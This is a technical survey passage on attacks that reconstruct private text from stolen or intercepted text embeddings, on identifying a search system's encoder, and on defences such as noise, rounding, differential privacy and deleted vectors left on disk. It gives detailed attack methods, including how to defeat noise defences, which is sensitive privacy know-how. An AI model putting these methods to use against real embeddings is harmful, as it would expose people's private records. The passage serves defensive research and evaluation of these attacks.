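An attacker who can query the encoder doesn't need leaked texts. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, introduced ZSInvert, which builds a text one token at a time. At each step, a language model supplies 30 likely next tokens for each of 30 partial texts. The attacker embeds all 900 results with the encoder and keeps the 30 closest to the target embedding.

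Starting from an empty text, this search has too many directions to explore, so the attack proceeds in stages:

1. The attacker prompts the language model with "tell me a story" and runs the search to get a rough guess.
2. The attacker prompts the model for a sentence similar to the guess and runs the search again.
3. A correction model reads the results so far and predicts the original text, which becomes the guess for another round of stage 2.

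The correction model never takes an embedding as input. The researchers trained it once, on reconstructions of 400 MS MARCO passages from a single encoder, Contriever, but it also improved reconstructions from encoders not used in its training. The table shows results for 32-token MS MARCO passages. Cosine similarity is measured between the reconstruction's embedding and the target embedding.

| Encoder | F1 before correction | F1 after | Cosine similarity before | Cosine similarity after |
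|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 32% | 54% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GTE | 38% | 53% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Contriever | 59% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Correction recovered more of the original words but moved the embedding further from the target. The search gives a high score to any text with a similar embedding, even if the wording is odd, whereas the correction model has learned what the original passages look like. It learned this from the collection used in the test, so it may help less with other kinds of text.

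ZSInvert's F1 on Contriever embeddings stayed between 48% and 53% as passages grew from 16 to 128 tokens, while Vec2Text's accuracy falls steeply with length. ZSInvert also often gets specific details right. From a passage about the cost of removing a 45-foot tree, it recovered the height and the $450 price, though in a different order.

The researchers left out the correction step when they attacked emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, because they cared more about sensitive content than exact wording. GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original. The encoder with the highest leakage, GTE-Qwen2, had the lowest F1 score, 22%. One reconstruction was a jumble of ungrammatical phrases, but it revealed that someone was congratulating the recipient on a promotion to "MD". GPT-4 only had to decide whether a reconstruction leaked *any* information,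 and the researchers didn't test how often it would report a leak if given a reconstruction of a different email. The result is good evidence that topics leak, but weak evidence of how much other information does.

Zhang and colleagues say ZSInvert needs many fewer queries than Vec2Text but don't give a count. If the attacker embeds every candidate, one search for a 32-token text takes about 29,000 queries, and the nine rounds used for MS MARCO take about 260,000. Vec2Text takes about five million queries to train, so ZSInvert would need fewer queries in total only for the first 20 or so texts, and a limit on queries would hinder it.

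### Learning the map during the search

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduced the number of queries by combining a guided search with a linear map. Their attacker embeds most candidates with a local encoder and uses a matrix *W* to predict what the victim's encoder would return. ALGEN's matrix converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's, while this one works in the opposite direction. The attacker learns it during the search, which repeats the following steps for each token:

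1. A language model proposes up to 1,000 varied next tokens.
2. The attacker embeds the resulting candidates locally and predicts their victim embeddings with the current *W*.
3. The attacker sends the most promising candidates to the victim's encoder and receives their true embeddings.
4. The attacker adds these new pairs to the earlier ones and recalculates *W*.
5. The attacker rescores all the candidates and keeps the best ten texts.

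In the first round, when no *W* exists yet, the attacker queries the encoder before making any predictions. The attacker then makes a fifth fewer queries each round as the predictions improve.

The recalculation uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in *W*:

$$\min_W\sum_i\|e_iW-\tilde e_i\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,\qquad W=(E^{\top}E+\lambda I)^{-1}E^{\top}\tilde E$$

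Here $e_i$ is the local embedding of a queried text, $\tilde e_i$ is its true embedding from the victim's encoder, and *I* is the identity matrix. The researchers set λ to 0.1. The penalty guarantees that the inverse exists even when the attacker has few pairs.

Each candidate's score is

$$S=Z(y)+\text{conf}\times Z(\cos)$$

where *y* is the language model's score for the new token, cos is the similarity between the candidate's embedding and the target, and *Z* puts both on a common scale. The confidence, conf, is the average cosine similarity between *W*'s latest predictions and the true embeddings. While *W* is unreliable, the language model's preferences count for more.

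Zero2Text used an average of 2,180 queries per text. Its ROUGE-L ranged from 17% to 26% across four encoders, on both MS MARCO passages and biomedical articles, and a stronger local encoder raised the range to 20–29%. It did better against OpenAI's two encoders than against GTR. From a passage about BACnet, a communication standard for buildings, it recovered the standard's name and purpose but little of the wording.

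Kim and colleagues also retested older attacks with 1,000 pairs from an unrelated collection. ALGEN scored 14% to 16%, Vec2Text 8% to 9%, and TEIA 5% to 7%. These scores show how much the older attacks depend on suitable training data, but Zero2Text also used far more queries. It made over 2,000 new ones for each text, whereas the older attacks reused the same 1,000 pairs. For a test set of 200 texts, that is about 436,000 queries, enough to train a much better Vec2Text inverter. Zero2Text makes most sense for an attacker who has a few valuable vectors and doesn't know what they are about.

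### Translating embeddings without any pairs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, an attack that needs neither text-embedding pairs nor queries to the victim's encoder. The attacker has a large set of vectors from an unknown encoder and knows only that they represent text in a particular language. Vec2vec translates these vectors into the space of an encoder that the attacker can use, where ordinary inversion methods apply.

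Translation is possible because texts that are similar according to one encoder tend to be similar according to another. Suppose the stolen vectors form three clusters, P, Q and R. The cosine similarity is 0.6 between P and Q, 0.3 between P and R, and 0.1 between Q and R. With a public encoder, the attacker finds similarities of 0.6 between medicine and nutrition, 0.3 between medicine and law, and 0.1 between nutrition and law. The attacker can then infer, without seeing any of the documents, that P is medicine, Q is nutrition and R is law.

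Vec2vec learns a much finer match by training neural networks on both sets of vectors. Discriminators push the translated vectors to look like real ones from the attacker's encoder. As in the hijacking attack on split learning, a discriminator ensures only that the vectors look right as a group, so the training includes further constraints. One of them penalizes any change after a round trip:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F_2(F_1(u))-u\|^2$$

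where $F_1$ translates a victim's vector *u* into the attacker's space and $F_2$ translates it back. Another constraint preserves the similarities between vectors. When the researchers removed either one, the translator failed completely.

Jha and colleagues tested whether a translated vector was closer to the true embedding of its text than to those of 8,191 other texts. For encoders built on different language models, the true embedding was closest in 82% to 100% of cases, while untranslated vectors almost never matched. The attack needs many stolen vectors. A translator from GTE to GTR found the right match 92% of the time with a million vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

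The match was much less precise for medical records, which differed from the Wikipedia-based training text. For translations from GTR to E5, the success rate fell from 84% to 1%, although the average cosine similarity barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. A translated vector can be in the right region of the space but closer to the embeddings of thousands of other records than to the correct one.

Such a vector may nevertheless reveal the topic. The researchers compared translated embeddings of medical records with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two encoders came from different families, at least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of records. The rate was 3% to 20% without translation and at least 76% with the correct embeddings. The researchers also applied an inverter to the translated embeddings of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of encoders,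 GPT-4o classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing information. The attack recovered the topic but not the wording of an email about an expense report awaiting approval, producing a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement".

Training is unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the neural networks with a simpler procedure that matches clusters much as in the example above. The procedure then uses each stolen vector's similarities to the matched clusters as coordinates shared by both spaces. With these coordinates, it pairs the vector with the average of its nearest neighbours in the other space, fits a linear map to these approximate pairs, and refines the map repeatedly. It aligned the spaces at least as well as vec2vec, using about 60,000 vectors and an ordinary processor, so an attacker no longer needs expensive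 hardware for this step.

Matching by similarities can fail if the data are too symmetrical. If all three similarities in the example were 0.3, nothing would distinguish medicine from law. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that two models of the same data have a unique alignment if and only if no symmetry of the data leaves both the distances and the distribution unchanged. Exact symmetry is rare because a tiny irregularity destroys it, but common training methods for encoders spread vectors as evenly as possible over a sphere, which brings them closer to symmetry. Syrota and colleagues tested their alignment method on images and cell data, so it remains an open question how often near-symmetry would protect text embeddings.

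### What the attacker must have

The table compares the requirements. The query count for ZSInvert is the estimate above, and the other figures come from the main experiments.

| Attack | Encoder queries | Texts paired with embeddings | Access to the right encoder | Knowledge of the subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | About 5 million for training, up to 3,200 per text | About 5 million, collected through the queries | Needed | Improves results |
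| TEIA | None | 8,000 leaked | Not needed | Leaked texts should resemble the target |
| ALGEN | None if pairs have leaked | About 1,000 | Not needed | Improves results greatly |
| ZSInvert | About 260,000 per text | None | Needed | Not needed |
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 per text | None in advance | Needed | Not needed |
| vec2vec | None to the victim's encoder | None, but 50,000 or more embeddings | Not needed | Language needed, similar subjects improve results |

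An attacker using ALGEN can't calculate *W* from leaked embeddings without the corresponding texts. A similar table in *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) mistakenly lists ALGEN as needing only the embeddings, which would make it far more dangerous.

### Finding out which encoder a system uses

ZSInvert and Zero2Text work only if the attacker queries the right encoder. The Embedding Inference Attack can identify which encoder a search system uses, but it does not recover vectors or text. The attacker submits queries and sees which documents the system returns, but not their order or similarity scores. Raelijohn and colleagues assume that the documents are public and that the attacker has a list of possible encoders that includes the right one.

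The attacker builds a copy of the search system with each candidate encoder, submits the same query to all of them, and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|S_v\cap S_c|}{|S_v\cup S_c|}$$

where $S_v$ and $S_c$ are the sets of documents returned by the victim's system and by the copy. If the victim's system returns documents 12, 40 and 77 and a copy returns 12, 40 and 91, the two sets share two of four documents, so *J* is 0.5. The same encoder should always give 1, so the attacker rules out that candidate. The attacker continues until only one remains.

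In a test with 13 public encoders, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions could each identify the encoder alone with three documents per query, and 4,547 could with five. All 11 strings of random characters identified the encoder, probably because encoders learn little about such inputs and so differ in which documents they place closest. Nine of the 11 still worked when the victim's system reranked its results with a second model. The attack also succeeded against a complete question-answering system with three possible encoders. Its language model usually refused to answer the random strings, but the system still displayed the documents it had retrieved.

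The system can make the attack harder by returning only documents above a minimum similarity to the query. At a threshold of 0.6, 194 questions were still useful, but none of the random strings were. This threshold did not affect search quality with one large encoder, but with another, LaBSE, it reduced the share of relevant documents found from 54% to 2%.

The attacker's copies must also split and index the documents in the same way as the original, or they could return different results even with the right encoder. The attack's assumptions don't hold for a company that searches private documents or uses an encoder it trained itself. Even when the documents are public, users' questions may contain private information. For example, a student using a homework service might mention a relative's illness. To read such a question, the attacker would still have to intercept its embedding and invert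 it.

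## Adding noise to embeddings and other ways of altering them

An attacker who steals or intercepts an embedding normally gets the exact numbers the encoder produced. Data owners can prevent this by altering each embedding before storing or sending it. They usually add random noise, which *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* lists as a common defence.

An owner can reverse encryption or a secret rotation, but nobody can remove random noise exactly. Noise degrades the owner's searches as well as the attacker's reconstructions, so it is worth adding only if it degrades the reconstructions much more than the searches.

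### Gaussian noise

Morris and colleagues tested the simplest version, which adds an independent random number to each number in the embedding:

$$\varphi_{\text{noisy}}(x)=\varphi(x)+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each of an embedding's *d* numbers moves the embedding by about σ√*d*. With 768 numbers and σ = 0.01, it moves by about 0.28, which turns an embedding of length 1 by roughly 15 degrees.

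They used Vec2Text with ten correction steps to attack GTR-base embeddings of texts of up to 32 tokens. They measured search quality by nDCG@10, which equals 1 when the top ten results are the best available and in the best order.

| Noise level σ | Typical displacement | Search quality (nDCG@10) | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.302 | 80.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.302 | 72.3% |
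| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.296 | 10.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

With noise at σ = 0.01, BLEU fell to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. At σ = 0.1, search stopped working. (The paper's main text says that noise of 0.1 preserves search, but this appears to be a misprint for 0.001.) Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five collections and found the same pattern, with the best trade-off again at 0.01.

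The noise has little effect on search because most of each displacement is at right angles to the query embedding *q* and doesn't change the document's score. The score is the dot product of the two embeddings, so adding noise η to the document's embedding changes the score by η · *q*, which is typically 0.01 when *q* has length 1.

Vec2Text, by contrast, takes all 768 numbers as input, and Morris and colleagues trained it only on clean embeddings. They warned that an inverter trained with noise might recover more.

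### How much information the noise removes

The geometry that protects search also helps an attacker. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the text down to two versions, whose clean embeddings are a distance *D* apart, and picks the one closer to the noisy embedding. This choice is wrong only if the noise moves the embedding more than halfway towards the other version, which happens with probability

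$$P(\text{error})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. Vec2Text's second guess about the glass artist Nabo Gass had the wrong day and town of birth, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target. For embeddings of length 1, that corresponds to a distance of 0.14. At σ = 0.01, an attacker choosing between two such versions would err about once in a trillion attempts. At σ = 0.1, the error rate would be 24%.

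Noise at the recommended level therefore removes very little of the information needed to tell similar texts apart. It makes the right text harder to find, but an attacker may overcome that with a better search or inverter.

### An attacker who expects the noise

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an inverter, DAEI, in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. Their attacker doesn't know the encoder's architecture or parameters and never receives a clean embedding. The attacker can submit any text and get back a noisy embedding, so it can collect millions of noisy training pairs. The attacker also knows that the noise is Gaussian, and either knows σ or estimates it by submitting one text repeatedly and measuring how much the embeddings vary. With 768 numbers per embedding, ten submissions are enough to estimate σ to within about 1%.

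Ordinary Vec2Text struggles in this setting because it compares two noisy embeddings. Let *e* be the clean target embedding and ê the clean embedding of the current guess. The corrector sees the difference

$$(e+\eta_1)-(\hat e+\eta_2)=(e-\hat e)+(\eta_1-\eta_2)$$

The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add to 2σ². At σ = 0.01, the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39, so even a perfect guess seems wrong by that much. As the guesses improve, noise makes up more and more of the signal the corrector receives. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap".

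Their solution is a denoiser, a neural network *h* that estimates the clean embedding *e* from the noisy one, *y* = *e* + η. Training would normally minimize the squared error ‖*h*(*y*) − *e*‖², but the attacker doesn't have *e*. Expanding the error shows what is missing:

$$\|h(y)-e\|^2=\|h(y)\|^2-2\,e\cdot h(y)+\|e\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the denoiser, so training can ignore it. Since *e* = *y* − η, the middle term requires only the average of η · *h*(*y*). A result called Stein's lemma supplies this for Gaussian noise:

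$$\mathbb E[\eta\cdot h(y)]=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\operatorname{div}h(y)],\qquad \operatorname{div}h(y)=\sum_i\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i}$$

The divergence, div *h*, measures how strongly each output number follows the corresponding input number. A denoiser that follows its input closely also passes on the noise. Substituting this into the error gives Stein's unbiased risk estimate:

$$\|h(y)-y\|^2+2\sigma^2\operatorname{div}h(y)-d\sigma^2$$

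The estimate contains no clean embedding, but on average it equals the true squared error. Two trivial denoisers illustrate this:

- **Copying the input:** The first term is 0 and the divergence is *d*, so the estimate is *d*σ². This is exactly the average squared error of a noisy embedding.
- **Always returning the same vector *c*:** The divergence is 0, and the estimate averages ‖*c* − *e*‖², which is again the true error.

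A useful denoiser does better than either by learning where real embeddings lie. Embeddings of real text occupy only part of the available space, and noise pushes them out of that part. To save computation, the researchers estimated the divergence using five random vectors with entries of plus or minus one instead of calculating 768 derivatives.

They trained the attack in four stages, using up to seven million texts from web searches and online questions and answers:

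1. They trained the denoiser on noisy embeddings alone.
2. They trained an inverter to produce text from denoised embeddings.
3. They trained the denoiser and the inverter together, so that the denoiser would preserve the details that the inverter needs. Where the two goals conflicted, they removed the part of the inverter's gradient that worked against denoising.
4. They trained a corrector that compares the denoised target with the denoised embedding of each guess.

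The table shows results at σ = 0.01 for reconstructions of up to 32 tokens, with BLEU first and token F1 second.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 63%, 87% | 44%, 76% |
| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | 13%, 50% | 8%, 32% |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | 19%, 58% | 12%, 40% |
| Denoiser without joint training | 36%, 72% | 27%, 59% |
| DAEI | 49%, 77% | 32%, 63% |

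Retraining Vec2Text on noisy embeddings helped only a little, whereas DAEI regained more than 70% of the attack's BLEU score without noise. A BLEU score of 49% is slightly below the 57% for the second guess about Nabo Gass, so a typical reconstruction would probably contain most of the original words but get some details wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report exact matches or how often names were recovered, so it is unclear how often sensitive details survive.

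The attack also worked on kinds of text that were not in the training data. On medical exam questions, BLEU was 49%, compared with 17% for the retrained Vec2Text and 67% without noise. News articles were hard to reconstruct both with noise (8%) and without it (10%).

On GTR embeddings, the first-stage denoiser removed only 29% of the mean squared error, yet it nearly doubled BLEU. Joint training then made the denoiser slightly less accurate but raised BLEU by another 13 points, which suggests that preserving the right details matters more than removing the most noise.

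More noise weakened the attack gradually. DAEI was trained only at σ = 0.01, but it still scored 46% on GTR embeddings at 0.015 and 40% at 0.02. A denoiser trained at those higher levels might do better. Morris and colleagues did not measure search quality between 0.01 and 0.1, so their results don't show how much noise an owner could add before search suffers badly.

The effect of a given noise level also depends on the length of the embeddings. At σ = 0.01, noisy GTE embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the clean ones, while noisy GTR embeddings averaged only 0.92, probably because these GTR embeddings are shorter, so the same noise is proportionally larger.

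DAEI may understate the danger because its attacker never uses clean embeddings. GTR and GTE are public, so an attacker who recognized the encoder could run a clean copy, train the denoiser on clean examples and embed every guess without noise. Even without a clean copy, the attacker could submit each guess ten times and average the embeddings, which would cut the variance of their noise to a tenth. A service could prevent averaging by always returning the same noisy embedding for the same text, but that would not stop an attacker with a copy of the encoder.

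### Rounding the numbers

Seputis and colleagues tested quantization, which stores each number with less precision. In one version, the system divides every number by the largest in the embedding, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number:

$$q=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{127}{\max(e)}\,e\right),\qquad \hat e=\frac{\max(e)}{127}\,q$$

The system stores *q*, which needs only 8 bits per number, and uses ê for search. Another version first shifts the numbers so that they fill the whole 8-bit range. Owners may want quantization anyway because it saves storage. Unlike Gaussian noise, it has no noise level to tune.

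The two versions gave almost identical results. Across five collections, BLEU fell from 36–63% to 16–27%, while search quality changed by at most 0.005. The drop was smallest on Quora questions, from 36% to 27%.

The size of this effect is hard to explain. In an embedding of length 1 whose largest number is 0.15, rounding moves each number by at most 0.0006 and the whole embedding by about 0.01. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.001 moves it about three times as far, yet reduced BLEU by only a tenth in the 2023 test. Von Strauss also found that every prompt still had a distinct code after rounding to 8 bits. Something else in the test may have contributed to the drop, so an owner should not rely on quantization for privacy until others reproduce the result.

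The researchers did not retrain the inverter on rounded embeddings, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could do so or could try to restore the lost detail. Rounding is also not random, unlike adding noise. If the encoder always gives the same embedding for the same text, an attacker can reliably confirm a guess by embedding it, rounding the result in the same way and checking that it exactly matches the stolen embedding.

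### Noise aimed at chosen information

Ordinary differential privacy requires so much noise for a single embedding that researchers often use a weaker form, metric differential privacy, in which the protection depends on the distance between two embeddings:

$$\Pr[M(e)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon\|e-e'\|}\,\Pr[M(e')\in S]$$

With ε = 10, the probability of any outcome can differ by a factor of at most about 4 between two embeddings that are 0.14 apart. At a distance of 1, the limit is about 22,000, so the guarantee does little to hide a document's general subject.

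The Laplace mechanism meets this condition by adding noise in a random direction, and longer noise vectors are less likely. It treats all the numbers in an embedding alike. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) proposed SPARSE in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*. SPARSE adds more noise to the numbers that reveal what the owner wants to hide.

The owner lists sensitive words, such as names or diseases. SPARSE collects sentences that contain these words and makes a copy of each without them. It then trains a classifier to tell the embeddings of the two versions apart. At the same time, it trains a mask that has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the embedding. SPARSE multiplies each number by its mask value before passing it to the classifier, and a penalty favors masks that keep as few numbers as possible. High mask values therefore mark the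 numbers that best reveal whether a sentence contains sensitive words.

The noise η has a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\varepsilon\sqrt{\eta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\eta}\big)$$

where Σ is a diagonal matrix of the mask values, scaled so that their average is 1. The typical noise on each number grows with the square root of its mask value. A number with a mask value of 4 after scaling gets twice as much noise as one with a value of 1.

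Tsai and colleagues measured leakage as the share of sensitive words that appeared in Vec2Text's reconstructions. In the table, usefulness means nDCG@10 for the three search collections and agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity for STS12. Both defences used ε = 10.

| Collection | Leakage: none, Laplace, SPARSE | Usefulness: none, Laplace, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 60%, 22%, 19% | 74%, 61%, 65% |
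| Financial questions | 77%, 35%, 32% | 34%, 22%, 23% |
| Quora questions | 89%, 57%, 34% | 84%, 70%, 82% |
| Medical search | 88%, 30%, 12% | 32%, 27%, 30% |

SPARSE did much better than Laplace noise on the Quora and medical collections but only slightly better on the other two. On hospital notes, it reduced the recovery rate for diseases from 70% to 18%, while Laplace noise reduced it to 23%. But on a further set of sentence pairs, SPARSE leaked more than Laplace noise at ε = 20 and above.

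These tests were harder on the defences than those of Morris and colleagues, because Tsai and colleagues trained the attack models on embeddings altered by each defence. But the attackers had no denoiser, and using one made a large difference in DAEI.

Vec2Text was also less effective than a simple model that predicts whether each sensitive word is present. On STS12 at ε = 10, the simple model recovered 30% of the sensitive words from SPARSE's embeddings, while Vec2Text recovered 19%. The simple model recovered 33% from embeddings protected with Laplace noise. The real leakage is therefore higher than the table shows, and SPARSE's advantage on this collection is small.

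SPARSE's formal guarantee is also weaker than it looks. SPARSE replaces a mask value of 0 with one millionth, so the corresponding number in the embedding gets almost no noise. If two texts' embeddings differ only in such numbers, the effective ε can be up to 1,000 times the stated one. The guarantee therefore depends on the mask identifying every number that carries sensitive information.

The paper's values of ε are difficult to interpret. At ε = 10, its sampling procedure would add noise with an average length of 768/10, or about 77, to each embedding. That much noise would make an embedding of length 1 useless, yet the reported embeddings remained useful. The experiments must have used a different scale, so their values of ε can't be compared with those in other papers.

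An owner who knows which words are sensitive could instead delete them before embedding the text. Tsai and colleagues found that deletion reduced usefulness on STS12 from 74% to 59%. They argue that SPARSE offers a better trade-off because it kept usefulness at 73% at ε = 20, but at that setting it still leaked 37% of the sensitive words. When they added enough noise to reduce leakage to 4%, usefulness fell to 34%, far below deletion's 59%. If an owner needs almost all the sensitive words to be unrecoverable, deletion is the better choice, provided that the software can find them all.

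### Learning which noise to add

Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, trained a neural network to choose the noise for each embedding. The network proposes a noise vector δ and a direction *v* of length 1. TextCrafter removes the part of δ that lies along *v* and scales the rest to a fixed length ρ:

$$e'=e+\rho\,\frac{\delta-(\delta\cdot v)v}{\|\delta-(\delta\cdot v)v\|}$$

The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards good choices. The score is

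$$-\alpha\|e'-e\|-\beta\,p(e')-\gamma\|e'-c\|$$

where *p* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text contains personal information and *c* is the centre of a group of embeddings. The network therefore learns to make an embedding look less personal and more like the centre of its group. The first term has no effect on this choice, because the noise always has length ρ.

The role of *v* is puzzling because the paper describes it as a sensitive direction, but the noise leaves the embedding unchanged along *v*. If the network found a direction that carried personal information, TextCrafter would preserve that information.

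Tang and colleagues tested whether classifiers could still use the altered embeddings. The table compares TextCrafter at ρ = 2.5 with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, where the noise vector has a similar length of about 2.8. Vec2Text's BLEU score was below 3% for both.

| Classification task | No defence | Gaussian noise | TextCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 95.5% | 65% | 76% |
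| Drug side effects | 98% | 63% | 75% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 98.5% | 73% | 79% |
| News topics | 86% | 63.5% | 74.5% |

TextCrafter kept accuracy 6 to 12 percentage points higher than Gaussian noise did, although accuracy still fell far below its original level. Accuracy for drug side effects was 75%, but the macro-F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, was only 51%, so the classifier may have been assigning most sentences to the most common class.

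Tang and colleagues did not test search, so their results are weak evidence about it. Sorting text into a few broad classes requires much less detail than ranking thousands of documents, and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 made search useless in the 2023 test.

TextCrafter's formal guarantees cover only how far and in which direction each embedding moves, not how much an attacker can reconstruct. Tang and colleagues argue that adaptive attackers soon filter out Gaussian noise, but they report no test of TextCrafter against such an attacker. Someone who can submit text and receive the protected embeddings could train an inverter on them without access to the network that chose the noise.

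### What a formal guarantee promises about reconstruction

A defence that has only passed tests may fail against a new attack, whereas a formal bound applies to every possible attacker. The bound depends on κ, the attacker's chance of success without seeing the protected data. If the attacker knows that a record is one of ten equally likely candidates, κ is 0.1.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which relaxes the standard definition by a small extra probability δ, the attacker's chance of success is at most

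$$e^{\varepsilon}\kappa+\delta$$

With ten candidates, this is 27% at ε = 1. Above ε = 2.3 it exceeds 100%, so the bound rules out nothing.

Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, give a tighter bound for Gaussian noise:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Δ is the greatest distance that replacing one record can move the numbers, measured before noise is added. The table compares the two bounds for ten candidates and δ = 0.000001.

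| ε | General bound | Bound for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 20% |
| 8 | No limit | 60% |
| 16 | No limit | 92% |
| 32 | No limit | 99.95% |

With a budget of 8, an attacker could pick the right record from ten candidates up to 60% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the limit would be about 6%, compared with 0.1% from guessing. The same budget can therefore protect reasonably well against a stranger but poorly against someone who already knows a lot about the victim.

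Margaryan and Gupta study an owner who trains a classifier on private embeddings and publishes only the classifier, with noise added to its parameters. Standard differential privacy must hide the replacement of a record by any other. Ball differential privacy hides only replacements by records with the same label whose embeddings lie within a chosen distance *r*. For the classifier in their main tests, trained on *n* records with a regularization strength λ,

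$$\Delta=\frac{2r}{2+\lambda n}$$

so halving *r* halves the noise. At ε = 2, with *r* set to the median distance between records with the same label, accuracy on customer questions to a bank rose from 27% to 64%. On news topics, it rose by less than one percentage point.

The guarantee is narrower, however, because it only limits how well an attacker can pick out a record from nearby candidates. This limit is the same for any *r*, but a smaller *r* covers fewer candidates. The method may still let an attacker discover which neighbourhood a record belongs to. With text embeddings, that could reveal a document's subject even if its exact wording stays hidden.

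The Gaussian bound also applies to a single noisy embedding. Suppose an attacker has ten candidate wordings, all within Δ = 0.14 of a reference text's embedding. At σ = 0.01, Δ/σ is 14 and the bound on the attacker's chance of picking the right wording is practically 100%, so it guarantees no protection. Reducing the bound to 60% would require a σ of about 0.09, close to the level at which search failed.

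Hiding the subject as well takes far more noise. One of Tang and colleagues' comparisons used ordinary differential privacy for single embeddings, with ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001. For embeddings of length 1, this requires a σ of more than 2, over 20 times the level that made search useless. The film-review classifier then scored 52.5%, barely better than chance.

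## Restricting access to the vectors and the encoder

Noise changes what an attacker can learn from a stolen vector. A data owner can also try to withhold what an inversion attack requires. The attacker must first obtain the vectors, and then usually queries the encoder to collect paired data and test guesses. The stolen vectors must also be in the form the encoder produces, which the owner can prevent by transforming them with a secret key.

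### Guarding the stored vectors

Every kind of inversion requires the vectors, so keeping them away from attackers prevents it. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention policies that suit the source text, so a hospital would protect the embeddings of its records as it protects the records themselves. They add that an organization that keeps only embeddings to reduce the personal data it holds may still be storing recoverable text.

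Many vector databases store each passage of text next to its vector, so someone who steals the database can read the text directly. Inversion matters when vectors exist without their text, as on a rented server that receives only embeddings, or in a system whose owner has deleted the documents but not all of their vectors.

### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Vector databases often arrange their vectors in a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, which links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search moves along these links towards the query. Removing a vector would break some of the paths, so many databases only mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results.

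Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what an attacker could recover by reading the index files directly, for example from a backup. They put 5,000 Wikipedia articles, embedded with GTR-base, into three systems and tried to delete 500 of them:

- **ChromaDB:** The database reported that the records were gone, but the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the index, practically unchanged.
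- **FAISS:** The type of index they used doesn't support deletion and returns an error, so all the vectors remained.
- **Weaviate:** The files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the vectors remained. The researchers couldn't extract any to confirm this.

Only the ChromaDB test shows that an attacker can extract a vector after it appears to have been deleted. The test is strong evidence that ChromaDB has this problem, and the design that causes it is common.

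The researchers then ran the released Vec2Text inverter on deleted vectors. From biographies of 98 living people, it recovered 25.5% of person names, 46.4% of places, 44.7% of nationalities and similar affiliations, and 6.2% of organizations. The result for names is the most convincing, because an inverter could often guess a common nationality correctly. With only 98 biographies, sampling error could shift the result for names by about nine percentage points. In a stricter test, the researchers picked 50 deleted records with names and other details that appeared nowhere in the remaining data. The inverter recovered such details from nine of them.

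The inverter failed to recover most of the text, with ROUGE-L scores of 19% for the biographies and 21% for the 500 Wikipedia articles. Even these scores overstate the recovery, because the inverter scored 7% on vectors that the researchers had overwhelmed with noise.

Length probably explains much of the shortfall. The articles ran to 512 characters, or about 80 words, while the inverter was trained to produce about 25, so even a perfect copy of the first 25 words would have scored less than 50%. Length may also explain why the attack failed on 100 real intensive-care notes, with a ROUGE-L below 1%, whereas Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of names from hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. An owner who embeds documents in short pieces may therefore face a greater risk than the new results suggest.

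In one set of 1,000 invented medical records, the inverter recovered 49.9% of surnames and 73.4% of genders, but no dates of birth or record numbers. It produced no correct surnames from 200 random vectors, so the surname figure is good evidence of a leak. The gender figure is much weaker evidence, because guessing would be right about half the time.

The paper's most striking figure is 100% recovery of "age and gender markers" from 1,000 records produced by Synthea, a patient simulator. The paper doesn't define these markers or report how often guessing would get them right. Recovering exact ages would be a serious leak, because they are hard to guess. But if every record follows a template that includes a phrase such as "year-old", an inverter could reproduce the phrase every time without learning anyone's age.

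Chakraborttii and colleagues also conclude that an attacker needn't know which encoder the victim used. Their test doesn't support this, because it used three other encoders only to measure how similar the finished reconstructions were to the originals. When they applied the inverter for GTR-base to OpenAI embeddings, ROUGE-L was 2%.

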